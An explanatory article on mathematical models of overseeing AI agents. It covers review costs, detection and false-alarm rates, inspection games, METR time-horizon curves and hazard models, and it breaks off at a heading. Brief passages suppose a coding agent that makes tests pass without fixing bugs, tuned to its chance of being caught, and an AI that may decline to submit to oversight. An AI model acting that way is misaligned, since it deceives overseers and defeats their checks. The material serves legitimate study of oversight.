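# Mathematical models of overseeing AI agents: success probabilities, costs and rewards

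## The parts of an oversight model

A mathematical model of AI oversight is a short set of equations about an AI agent whose work someone may check. Its inputs are how often the agent's work is correct, how often a check finds a mistake when there is one, and the costs of checks, mistakes and undetected mistakes. A company or regulator can use the model to work out how much checking is worth paying for, and what kind. Similar models exist for tax audits, fare evasion and arms control.

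An oversight model has three parties. The *agent* is the AI system whose actions need watching. The *monitor* is the person or AI system that checks those actions. The *principal* is the person or institution that both work for and that sets the rules and rewards. In a software company, the agent might be a program that writes code changes, the monitor a senior engineer, and the principal the company. One person can hold two of these roles, as when the owner of a small project reviews her own agent's code. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight largely by two activities, monitoring a system and intervening when something needs correcting. The simplest models combine both in a single act, the *review*, in which the monitor looks at one action and either accepts or flags it.

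### Why not check everything

Checking everything an AI agent does is usually too much work. The best evidence comes from software, where a proposed change (a "pull request") traditionally waits for another developer to approve it. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) cites a figure from the code-hosting site GitHub that AI agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026. The paper also examines 50 documents about the future of pull requests. The most common complaint, found in 35 of them, was that reviewers cannot keep up. Vendors wrote 22 of the documents, and some of those vendors sell products meant to solve the problem, so the count is better evidence that people are worried about overload than that reviewers are overloaded.

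*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured the overload at one mid-sized software company that had told its engineers to double their output with AI. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read. The share of changes that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. Automated reviewers filled much of the gap, reviewing 84% of changes, up from roughly 19%. The rate at which developers later reverted changes stayed flat, which is mildly reassuring, though reverts are a coarse measure of quality.

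Public code may show something similar. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests, and only about 10% of the reviewed ones had human reviewers alone. Much of the 61% reflects which projects the agents work in, since in repositories with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, 29% of the agents' and 35% of the humans' had no review. The lack of a recorded review also does not prove that there was no oversight. Treude and Baltes point out that a developer who inspects a change in a conversation with the agent may leave no trace on the pull request.

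*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that AI reviewers can inspect every change more cheaply than people can, and that pairing AI authors with human reviewers is a dead end. Even if that is right, AI reviewers still miss some faults and reject some good work, so whether one is worth running depends on how often it makes each mistake.

A more accurate agent does not automatically need less checking. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) ran several AI models on six document tasks typical of financial firms and measured how much of the output a human would still have to inspect to keep residual errors within 1%. When the models gave no indication of their confidence, the human had to inspect all of it, having no grounds for skipping anything. When the models had to cite their sources and state their confidence, the share to inspect fell to 49%, and the error limit held in 17 of 20 configurations.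 Accuracy fell slightly between the two setups, from 96.2% to 94.8%, so the saving came entirely from the reviewer having some idea where to look.

Knowing that we can't check everything doesn't tell us what to skip. Turocy and von Stengel (2003) argue in *Game Theory*, an introduction to the mathematics of interacting decisions, that formal modelling helps partly because it makes the decision maker list the players and their options, and think about how each player will react. A model of oversight also requires numbers for things that people prefer to leave vague, such as the cost of throwing away good work.

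### Four outcomes and their prices

An action is either correct or faulty, and a monitor either accepts it or flags it. The four possible outcomes are a correct action accepted, a correct action flagged, a faulty action flagged (caught) and a faulty action accepted (missed). "Faulty" needs a definition that does not depend on the monitor's verdict. Lijo (2026) gives a workable one in *Counting the Bandages*: a defect is anything the task's owner would send back if an independent audit found it.

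Three probabilities determine how often each outcome occurs. The success probability $p$ is the chance that an action is correct. The detection probability $d$ is the chance that a review of a faulty action flags it, and the false-alarm probability $f$ is the chance that a review of a correct action flags it. The other three parameters set what the outcomes are worth to the principal, who gains $V$ from accepting a correct action and loses $L$ from accepting a faulty one. Each review costs the principal $c$.

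As an example, an AI agent submits code changes to a company's product. Nine in ten are correct ($p = 0.90$). A correct change is worth $V = 10$, a faulty one that reaches customers costs $L = 60$, and a review costs $c = 4$, all in the same arbitrary unit. A review flags four in five faulty changes ($d = 0.8$) and wrongly flags one in twenty correct ones ($f = 0.05$). The company discards every flagged change, which is then worth 0.

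| Outcome of a reviewed change | Probability | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | $p(1-f) = 0.855$ | $V = 10$ | 8.55 |
| Correct and flagged | $pf = 0.045$ | 0 | 0 |
| Faulty and caught | $(1-p)d = 0.080$ | 0 | 0 |
| Faulty and missed | $(1-p)(1-d) = 0.020$ | $-L = -60$ | −1.20 |

The quantity to compare is the *expected value*, the average result over many repetitions, with each outcome weighted by its probability. If the company accepts every change unseen, it gains 10 nine times in ten and loses 60 the tenth time:

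$$pV - (1-p)L = 0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 60 = 3.$$

If it reviews every change, it collects the contributions in the table and pays for the review:

$$p(1-f)V - (1-p)(1-d)L - c = 8.55 - 1.20 - 4 = 3.35.$$

Reviewing changes is better than not reviewing them, but only by 0.35 per change. Over a thousand changes, the company spends 4,000 on reviewers, who avert 4,800 in losses by catching 80 faulty changes and lose 450 in value by rejecting 45 good ones. If review cost more than 4.35 per change, the company would do better without it. More than a third of the changes the monitor flags (45 of 125) are good, even though it rarely raises a false alarm, because good changes are so much more common than faulty ones.

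People who evaluate monitors often report $d$ but omit $f$. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which deals with language models that oversee other systems' recommendations, explains how an overseer can have both a 99% hit rate and a 58% false-alarm rate, meaning that it rejects 58% of the correct recommendations. In the running example, a free monitor with these rates would avert 5.94 per change in losses and throw away 5.22 in good work, leaving the company with 3.72. That is only 0.72 more than the company gets with no review, so the monitor would be worse than no review if it cost 1. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) treats the checking of AI-assisted work as a problem of telling signals from noise, so it assigns a value to all four outcomes. It warns that a test which scores only the errors caught will reward suspicion.

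The example simplifies in two ways. It assumes that a flagged change is discarded and so worth 0. Real teams often repair flagged changes, and a repaired change is worth more than 0, so the example probably undervalues review. The example also uses expected value, which treats a certain gain of 3 and a gamble that averages 3 as equally good, whereas a company that fears a ruinous outage would prefer the certain gain. Turocy and von Stengel account for this by letting payoffs measure how much a player minds an outcome, including any fear or embarrassment. $L$ can then be well above the cost of repairs.

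### Three kinds of model

The running example treats *failures as chance events*. The agent gets one change in ten wrong, whether or not anyone checks. Models of this kind have only one decision maker, the party that decides what to check. Turocy and von Stengel note that a game with a single player is usually called a decision problem. These models suit questions such as whether a review is worth its cost, how long it should last, and how much a better agent or monitor would save. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) has a compact version for scanned forms, with a chance that each field is correct, a loss for an error, a cost of review and an allowance for errors that remain after review.

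Even a simple model can give a surprising result. Lijo considers a worker who checks an AI draft for only as long as checking is worth the time. If a draft contains a defect, finding it takes 5 minutes on average and fixing it takes 10, while a missed defect wastes 600 minutes of somebody's time. With these figures, the worker misses a defect in about 0.85% of drafts, whether the AI errs in 5% of drafts or 30%. A better AI shortens the checking but doesn't reduce the defects in the finished work until its own error rate drops below 0.85%. The worker then stops checking, and further improvements in the AI do reduce defects. The exactly constant rate depends on the worker knowing the AI's true error rate and on a particular curve for how fast people find defects. Lijo reports that with other curves the rate drifts.

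A chance-event model cannot represent an agent that knows something about its own work. Suppose the coding agent can tell its changes apart. Half are routine and 99% likely to be correct, and the other half are shaky and 81% likely to be correct, so the average is still 0.90. If the agent asks for review only on the shaky half, the expected value per change rises from 3.35 to about 5.36, with half as many reviews. Representing this requires a model in which the agent *shares the principal's aim but has private information*. The monitor may also have private information, such as which customers depend on a feature. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) is built on this pattern. The AI and the human each observe something hidden from the other, the AI either acts or asks, and the human incurs the oversight cost only if the AI asks and she decides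 to step in. Such models can be used to study when an agent should ask and what the human can infer from whether it asks.

That model depends heavily on the assumption of a shared aim. *The Oversight Game* (2025) has the same choice between acting and asking, but gives the AI and the human separate reward functions that may differ. The human cannot override an AI that chooses to act, so safety depends on whether the AI submits to oversight.

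An agent may also have an *aim that differs* from the principal's. A coding agent whose training rewards accepted changes could gain by making the tests pass without fixing the bug. Its behaviour depends on its chance of getting caught, so the principal cannot measure its failure rate once and treat it as fixed. Models of this kind can address how often to inspect, how large a penalty to set, and how compliance changes with either. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) sets up such a contest between a problem-solving AI and an auditor. It links the contest to the older theory of inspection games, in which a larger penalty can reduce inspection without changing the rate of violations. The monitor's aim can also differ from the principal's. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a worker decides how much to hand to an AI and how hard to verify the result, and the model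 treats the worker's interests separately from the institution's.

A cautious modeler who assumes the worst of the agent needs more inputs, such as what the agent gains by cheating, and those are harder to measure than an error rate. If the agent does not respond to inspection at all, the plain chance-event model is the right one.

### Equilibrium, mixed strategies and commitment

When two parties respond to each other, the expected value of each party's options depends on what the other does, so neither can simply pick the option with the highest expected value. Game theorists therefore look for an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. In an example from Turocy and von Stengel, two firms both buy low-bandwidth equipment. Neither gains by upgrading alone, since a fast connection is useless if the other end is slow. Both would be better off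 if both upgraded, and that is an equilibrium too. An equilibrium is therefore stable but not necessarily good for the players, and a model with several equilibria does not by itself predict which one will occur.

Some games have no equilibrium in which each player chooses a single action with certainty. In a *mixed strategy*, a player chooses among its actions at random with fixed probabilities. For example, a software vendor might inspect one in ten customers, chosen at random, for licence breaches. In Turocy and von Stengel's version of this game, a customer gains 10 by cheating unnoticed and loses 90 if caught, so at the equilibrium inspection rate of one in ten, cheating gains the customer nothing on average.

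The order of moves also matters. *Commitment*, in oversight, is the principal's ability to credibly promise to follow an inspection rule. Turocy and von Stengel give the example of an internet provider and a customer. If the two choose at the same time, the provider offers low quality, the customer expects this and does not buy, and each gets a payoff of 1. If the provider can commit to high quality first, and the customer can see this, the customer buys and each gets 2. A company that promises to inspect one code change in ten is trying to commit in the same way. But if the promise works and the agent behaves, the inspections find nothing, and the company has an incentive to stop paying for them.

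## Estimating how often the agent succeeds

The running example gives the coding agent the same success probability, $p = 0.90$, for every change it submits. That may be an accurate average for last month's changes, but a one-line fix is easier than a rewrite of the payment system. If the company starts giving the agent bigger jobs, $p$ will fall and the company's calculation will be wrong. A better model replaces $p$ with a function $S(t)$, the probability that the agent succeeds at a task of length $t$, where length is usually measured as the time a skilled person would need.

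### METR's success curve

The best-known estimates of $S(t)$ come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed people on a set of mostly software tasks, ran AI agents on the same tasks, and fitted a curve to each agent's results:

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $h$ is the agent's *50% time horizon*, the human working time at which the curve crosses 50%, and $\beta$ sets how steeply the probability of success falls around $h$. The odds of success are $(h/t)^\beta$, so with $\beta = 1$, doubling the task's length halves the odds. OpenAI's o3, a leading model when the paper came out, had a horizon of about 110 minutes.

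According to METR's methods page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the human times come from skilled professionals who have never seen the project before. An engineer who knows the code would be faster, so a change that takes the company's own engineer an hour may count as a two-hour task on METR's scale. The horizon measures tasks by these human times, not by how long the agent works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Ten unrelated one-hour fixes count as ten one-hour tasks, not as one ten-hour task.

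The time a task takes a human is a rough guide to how hard it is for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the time horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty for AIs barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, and rises almost steadily outside that range. Difficulty therefore rises much less from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases in human time. If most of a company's changes take a person under half an hour, sorting them by that time may not help much in predicting which ones an agent will fail.

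### A constant chance of failure

METR's curve describes how success falls with length but not why. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offered a simple explanation. Suppose a task is a chain of small steps, the agent must get every step right, and each minute's worth of human work carries the same chance of a fatal mistake. The *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of task length that an agent still on course fails next, is then constant, and success decays like a radioactive isotope:

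$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}.$$

The 50% horizon $h$ is now a half-life, so doubling the length of a task squares the success probability. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

An agent with $h = 3$ hours succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person three hours. In this model, its hazard rate is $\ln 2 / 3 \approx 0.23$ per hour, or about 0.4% per minute of human work, and it succeeds on a one-hour task with probability $2^{-1/3} \approx 0.79$. Solving $2^{-t/3} = 0.8$ gives the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, $t = 3\log_2(1/0.8) \approx 0.97$ hours, or 58 minutes. For a 99% success rate, the task length falls to 2.6 minutes.

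The running example's $p = 0.90$ is this agent's success rate on changes that take a person about 27 minutes. With $V = 10$ and $L = 60$, accepting a change without review has positive expected value only if $p$ is above $60/70 \approx 0.857$. The agent's success rate falls below that at 40 minutes, so a modest increase in the size of the changes turns unreviewed acceptance into an expected loss. This holds $V$ and $L$ fixed, although a longer change is probably worth more and can do more damage.

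Ord compared the constant-hazard curve with METR's data by eye and judged that it fitted about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter fewer. He left a formal test to later work. Human success rates fell more slowly than a constant hazard implies. People succeeded at about half of tasks lasting an hour and a half and more than 20% of tasks lasting twelve hours, where a constant hazard would give a success rate under 1%. Ord suggested that people may be better at recovering from earlier mistakes, or that the human curve might combine results from people of different ability.

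### The 2026 revision

In early 2026 the constant hazard came under pressure. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, recounts the episode. Fergus Hamilton fitted *Weibull curves*, which add one parameter to Ord's:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^{\kappa}}.$$

This is the constant-hazard model when $\kappa = 1$. The hazard falls during the task if $\kappa < 1$ and rises if $\kappa > 1$. Hamilton found $\kappa$ between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models, and about 0.37 for humans. Ord then withdrew his hypothesis in a February 2026 post, concluding that agents' hazard rates fall during a task.

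The choice of curve matters most where an overseer would like to stop checking. Here are three curves with the same three-hour horizon:

| Curve with $h = 3$ hours | Success at 1 hour | Success at 12 hours | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 79% | 6% | 58 min | 2.6 min |
| METR's curve, $\beta = 1$ | 75% | 20% | 45 min | 1.8 min |
| Weibull, $\kappa = 0.7$ | 73% | 16% | 36 min | 0.4 min |

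At one hour the curves differ by a few percentage points, too little for a modest sample to detect, but their 99% horizons differ sixfold. This is partly why METR declines to publish 99% horizons, which would take many more very short tasks to measure. Even its 80% figures are not independent measurements. A METR note on the limits of time horizons (2026) explains that the fitted curve has only two parameters, so an agent's 80% horizon can fall when the agent gets better at the hardest tasks.

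### Falling hazards or a mix of tasks

If the hazard falls over time, an agent that has got through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second, so the monitor should concentrate on the start. Zhao shows that the success curve can't establish that the hazard falls, however much data goes into it.

Suppose half of all one-hour tasks are easy for the agent, with $p = 1$, and half are hard, with $p = 0.6$. Suppose too that every task has a constant hazard, so that a two-hour task is like two one-hour tasks of the same difficulty in a row. The agent never fails on easy tasks, and its success on hard ones drops from 0.6 at one hour to $0.6^2 = 0.36$ at two and $0.6^3 = 0.216$ at three. Average success therefore goes from 80% to 68% to about 61%. If we treat these averages as a single survival curve, 20% of runs fail in the first hour, 15% of the remaining runs fail in the second, and about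 11% of those still remaining fail in the third. The hazard appears to fall, although it is constant for every task, because hard tasks make up a shrinking share of the runs that have not yet failed.

Ord had noted this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao makes it exact with a *frailty model*, borrowed from the study of human mortality, in which some people are frailer than others in ways the data don't record. Task $i$, of length $t_i$, has a hidden difficulty $Z_i$ that multiplies its hazard:

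$$p_i = \exp\{-Z_i\,(t_i/s)^{k}\}.$$

Here $s$ is a scale, and the hazard within a task falls if $k < 1$, stays constant if $k = 1$ and rises if $k > 1$. Zhao proves that a METR curve with slope $\beta$ is compatible with every $k \ge \beta$ and no smaller $k$. If $\beta < 1$, the hazard within a task could therefore be falling, constant or rising. Comparing two horizons is a quick way to check the slope, because $\beta \le 1$ exactly when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original data, Ord gives an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of almost exactly a quarter.

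### What repeated runs add

Running the agent more than once on each task gives some of the missing information. In the example, two attempts at a one-hour task both succeed with probability $\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times 0.36 = 0.68$. If all the tasks had $p = 0.8$, this probability would be $0.8^2 = 0.64$. The difference of 0.04 comes from the variation between tasks.

METR's data contain much of this variation. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that, across the whole dataset, an AI's runs on a task all had the same outcome 83% of the time. The figure would be about 60% if the runs were independent given the task's length.

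Repeated runs can also show whether the hazard changes during a task. In the frailty model, the chance that two runs of a task of length $t$ both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds at length $2^{1/k}t$. In the example, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed 68% of the time, so $k$ can be estimated from the task length at which a single run succeeds 68% of the time. If that length is two hours, the hazard within tasks is constant ($k = 1$). If it is four hours, the hazard is falling ($k = 0.5$), and if it is about 85 minutes, the hazard is rising ($k = 2$).

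Zhao applied this method to METR's public data. The hazard did not appear to fall in any of several hundred variants of the analysis, and for some of the strongest models it appeared to rise. The estimate for GPT-5 in the newer data was $k \approx 2.2$. An anonymous paper that Zhao cites reached a similar conclusion independently. The evidence for a rising hazard is fragile, though. When Zhao excluded tasks in the newer data whose human completion times were estimated rather than measured, none of the ten strongest models showed a clearly rising hazard. The method also requires repeated runs of a task to be independent. If runs launched together share a glitch, their outcomes will match too often and the hazard will seem to rise.

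### The prefix assumption

METR never observes one task at two lengths, so $k$ describes what happens inside a task only if a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a two-hour task. Zhao calls this the *prefix assumption*. If long tasks are harder from the first step, success will fall steeply with length even if the hazard never rises within a task. Zhao proves that when results recorded only at the end of tasks fit the assumption, they can't rule out that it is false.

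Zhao tested the assumption directly in four experiments. Zhao fixed the design and analysis code before there were any results, but did not lodge them with an outside registry. In each arithmetic chain, the model received a starting number and two lists of coefficients, and had to apply $x_k = a_k x_{k-1} + b_k$ repeatedly. The first 24 steps of a 48-step chain were identical to a separate 24-step chain, so Zhao could compare the model's accuracy on the same steps. Each experiment used 100 new chains, with eight runs at each length. Three experiments used Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The fourth used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, with longer chains because 48 steps were too easy for it.

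| Experiment | Steps compared | Length of task | Drop in accuracy when the task is longer (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | First 24 | 24 or 48 | 15.5 points (10.7 to 20.1) |
| Replication, same settings | First 24 | 24 or 48 | 14.0 points (9.8 to 18.4) |
| Replication, recommended settings | First 24 | 24 or 48 | 12.8 points (8.3 to 17.6) |
| Decomposition | First 24 | 24 or 48 | 9.5 points (5.1 to 14.1) |
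| Second model | First 48 | 48 or 96 | 31.5 points (26.0 to 36.7) |

The assumption failed every time. In the pilot, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when those steps were the whole task, compared with 573 of 800 when more steps followed. The longer lists in the prompt seem to be the main cause. In the decomposition experiment, lengthening the lists while asking for the same 24 answers lowered the success rate by 11.5 points. The net drop was smaller because an added instruction slightly helped. On the second model, longer lists accounted for about half the drop in the success rate, and asking for more steps also lowered it.

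The experiments also recorded where each run first went wrong, which gives evidence about the hazard without relying on the prefix assumption. If the hazard never rose within a chain, a run would get all 48 steps right at least as often as two separate runs both get the first 24 right. In the pilot, the first rate was about 50 percentage points lower than the second, so on at least some chains the hazard was higher in the second half.

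Arithmetic chains are very different from software engineering, and Zhao tested only two fairly small models. We don't yet know whether a three-hour coding job is harder from its first minute than a one-hour job, though it seems plausible, since a bigger job usually comes with more code to read. Still, the experiments show that the assumption can fail badly, and a modeler who relies on it should have some evidence for it.

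### Retries and checkpoints

Retrying helps less when some tasks are harder than others. With $p = 0.8$ on every task, a second attempt would fix 80% of failures and leave 4% of tasks undone. In the half-easy, half-hard example, every failure comes from a hard task, so a second attempt fixes only 60% of failures and leaves 8% of tasks undone. With GPT-5's pattern, if the agent succeeds half the time on the mixed third of tasks, a retry fixes only one failure in six, because most failures are on tasks the agent never gets right. After one or two failures, it makes more sense to give the task to a person or a different system than to keep trying.

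Retrying also requires someone to notice the failure, and the earlier they notice, the less work is lost. Suppose the agent with the three-hour half-life attempts a three-hour task, checks are perfect, and a second attempt is independent of the first. If the company checks only at the end and allows one retry, the chance of success rises from 50% to 75%. If it checks after each hour and allows one retry of that hour's work, each hour's work succeeds with probability $1 - 0.206^2 \approx 0.957$, and the whole task succeeds 88% of the time. The agent also works about 3.5 hours on average instead of 4.5, though the company pays for more checks.

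The best spacing for checkpoints depends on the hazard. Equal spacing makes sense if the hazard is constant, because every hour carries the same risk. Early checks are more useful if the hazard falls, and late checks if it rises. The success curve doesn't show which applies, so the company has to record whether work is still correct at fixed points along the way. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) give an example of such records in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*. In 84,540 runs, agents could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or wait for a larger one. They took the small reward in about 18% of runs, and in 6% of runs they did so at the very start, which accounts for over a third of the failures. That looks like a steeply falling hazard. But the runs cover eight models and 64 experimental conditions, some of which told the agent to act as a child, so part of the fall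 could again come from mixing weak cases with strong ones.

A checkpoint may have a further benefit that Ord's model leaves out. With a constant hazard, an agent halfway through a task with no errors so far faces the same risk as an agent starting fresh from that point. In Zhao's decomposition experiment, however, when the model received the correct value at step 24 and did steps 25 to 48 as a new task, its error rate fell back to that of a short task. Splitting a long job into separate short ones might therefore prevent some errors as well as catch them, provided that someone verifies the value handed over.

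### Current success rates

METR's time-horizon estimates have risen so fast that its tasks are becoming inadequate for measuring them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The choice of statistical method has also started to matter more. Correcting one modelling mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, according to a METR note (Barry, 2026). By May 2026, METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

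METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on November 20 and added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports a weaker result for work that calls for judgment. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful.

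Success rates on real work are much lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents finish, without human help, the tasks that OpenAI's researchers give them. The figures below are as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Work handed to the agent | Period | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of 2–4 human hours | March 2026 | 23% |
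| Tasks of 2–4 human hours | October 2026 | 46% |
| Tasks of 4–8 human hours | March 2026 | 13% |
| Tasks of 4–8 human hours | October 2026 | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August–October 2026 | 79% |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | August–October 2026 | 25% |

Tasks in the longer band take about twice as long, so a constant hazard would predict a success rate of roughly $0.46^2 \approx 21\%$ for them in October. OpenAI's estimate was 35%. The March figure was also higher than predicted, at 13% rather than 5%. Agents may become less likely to fail as a task goes on, but a mix of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern, and success rates of 79% and 25% for different types of work make a mix very likely. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and OpenAI cautions that those choices may have changed between March and October.

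Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from the OpenAI data that benchmark horizons badly overstate what agents can do reliably on real work. His comparison implies an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes inside OpenAI, whereas extrapolating METR's trend gives 26.7 hours. The 12-minute figure is also an extrapolation. Drawing the type of curve METR uses through the middle of OpenAI's two October bands gives about 16 minutes, while fitting a constant hazard to the 2–4 hour band alone gives about 49 minutes. All three OpenAI estimates are far below 26.7 hours, though some of the gap may come from researchers giving agents tasks that nobody could have completed.

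The safest way for a company to estimate its own $p$ is to audit its own agent's work, sorted by type and length. Small audits give imprecise estimates. If 90 of 100 audited changes are correct, the 95% interval for $p$ runs from about 84% to 96%, so $p$ could be below 85.7%, the point below which accepting changes without review loses money. Running the agent six times on each of those 100 tasks would give a less precise estimate than running it once on each of 600 separate tasks, because runs of the same task often end the same way.

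## Estimating how often a monitor catches a failure

The running example also assumes a monitor that flags 80% of faulty changes ($d = 0.8$) and 5% of correct ones ($f = 0.05$). The company needs both numbers because a monitor could get a perfect $d$ by flagging everything or a perfect $f$ by flagging nothing.

Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, measured both for twelve AI reviewers of Verilog, a language for designing chips. Each reviewer read a specification and one module of code, and had to decide whether the module was correct without running it. There were 114 buggy modules and 114 correct ones. Here are five of the reviewers:

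| Reviewer | Buggy modules caught ($d$) | Correct modules rejected ($f$) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 96.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.5% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.7% | 41.2% |

GPT-4.1 caught more bugs than Claude Haiku 5.5 but was a far worse reviewer because it also rejected most of the correct modules. Eleven of the twelve reviewers caught at least 96% of the bugs, so $d$ alone would hardly distinguish them.

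### The alarm threshold

Many monitors produce a suspicion score, and the company sets the threshold at which a score raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold increases both $d$ and $f$. The *receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve* plots $d$ against $f$ at every threshold, from (0, 0), where the monitor never flags, to (1, 1), where it always does. Flagging at random gives the diagonal $d = f$, and a better monitor's curve lies further above it.

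For example, suppose the scores of correct and faulty changes follow two bell curves of equal width, with the curve for faulty changes centred 2.49 standard deviations higher. One threshold on this monitor gives the running example's $d$ and $f$. The table shows other thresholds, with the expected value per change when the company reviews everything.

| $f$ | $d$ | Value per change |
|---|---|---|
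| 1% | 56% | 2.29 |
| 5% | 80% | 3.35 |
| 8% | 86% | 3.44 |
| 20% | 95% | 2.90 |

Lowering the threshold slightly saves $(1-p)L$ for each unit of extra $d$ and costs $pV$ for each unit of extra $f$. The best threshold is therefore where the slope of the ROC curve equals

$$\frac{pV}{(1-p)L} = \frac{0.9 \times 10}{0.1 \times 60} = 1.5,$$

which here means $f \approx 8\%$.

False alarms can do harm beyond discarding good work. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tuned its code reviewer to miss somewhat more bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many. Users can adjust the threshold with written instructions, from reporting only the most critical problems to reporting as many as possible.

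Other changes improve the curve itself. When Mahmud asked GPT-4.1 to reason step by step before giving its verdict, its accuracy rose from 70% to 86%, mostly because it rejected fewer correct modules. Asking for the same reasoning after the verdict did not help the models Mahmud tested.

### When faults are rare

The share of flags that are right depends on how common faults are:

$$\frac{(1-p)d}{(1-p)d + pf}.$$

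In the running example, where 10% of changes are faulty, 64% of the monitor's flags are right. If only 0.1% were faulty, 1.6% of flags would be right. To get back to 64%, the monitor could flag only about one in 2,200 correct changes.

Test sets usually contain far more faults than real work does. Half of Mahmud's modules were buggy, and about 77% of GPT-5.4's rejections were correct. If 10% of the modules had been buggy, with the same $d$ and $f$, only about 27% of its rejections would have been correct.

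The best threshold also depends on how rare faults are. If 0.1% of changes are faulty and the costs stay the same, the target slope rises from 1.5 to about 167. The bell-curve monitor should then flag only the most suspicious changes, which catches about 21% of faults. But rare faults may be worth worrying about because they are expensive. If a missed fault costs 6,000 instead of 60, the best threshold returns to roughly where it was, and about 99% of flags are false alarms.

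### Detection and effort

A monitor's $d$ also depends on how hard it looks. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* gives two formulas for detection as a function of effort $s$, which could be minutes of reading or money spent on computing:

$$d(s) = 1 - e^{-\alpha s} \qquad\text{and}\qquad d(s) = 1 - \frac{1}{1+\alpha s}.$$

Here $\alpha$ measures how good the reviewer is at finding faults. A reviewer with twice the $\alpha$ needs half the effort to reach the same $d$.

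In the first formula, $\alpha$ is a hazard rate for discovery: each unit of effort has the same chance of finding a fault that is still hidden. Returns diminish because fewer and fewer faults remain hidden. The second formula follows if some faults are easier to find than others, with discovery rates that vary exponentially around a mean of $\alpha$. Reviewers tend to find the obvious faults first, so the remaining ones are harder to find as well as fewer. If we set both formulas to give $d = 0.8$ for one unit of effort, they diverge as effort grows:

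| Effort | $1 - e^{-\alpha s}$, with $\alpha = 1.61$ | $1 - 1/(1+\alpha s)$, with $\alpha = 4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 55% | 67% |
| One unit | 80% | 80% |
| Double | 96% | 89% |
| Quadruple | 99.8% | 94% |

The choice of formula therefore affects the best level of effort, which a later section works out.

Reviewers can't find some faults however long they look, such as a change that breaks a requirement nobody wrote down. Both formulas approach 100% as effort increases, which is too high when such faults exist. A simple correction is to multiply either formula by a ceiling $d_{\max}$. If 10% of faults are undetectable, $d_{\max} = 0.9$.

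Returns can diminish much faster than either formula predicts. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had AI agents search 20 open-source projects for bugs and counted how many they found of the 2,457 that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Turning up the reasoning effort of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, raised its cost from \$8 to \$131 and the share of bugs found from 5.3% to 17.3%. Extrapolated from the \$8 result, the exponential formula predicts 59% at \$131 and the other formula predicts 48%. The shortfall could be explained by a low ceiling on the share of bugs the model can find, or by bugs that vary more in difficulty than the second formula assumes.

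The formulas also don't cover $f$, which can change with effort. When Trębacz and colleagues gave OpenAI's reviewer more computing time, the main benefit was fewer false alarms.

### More than one monitor

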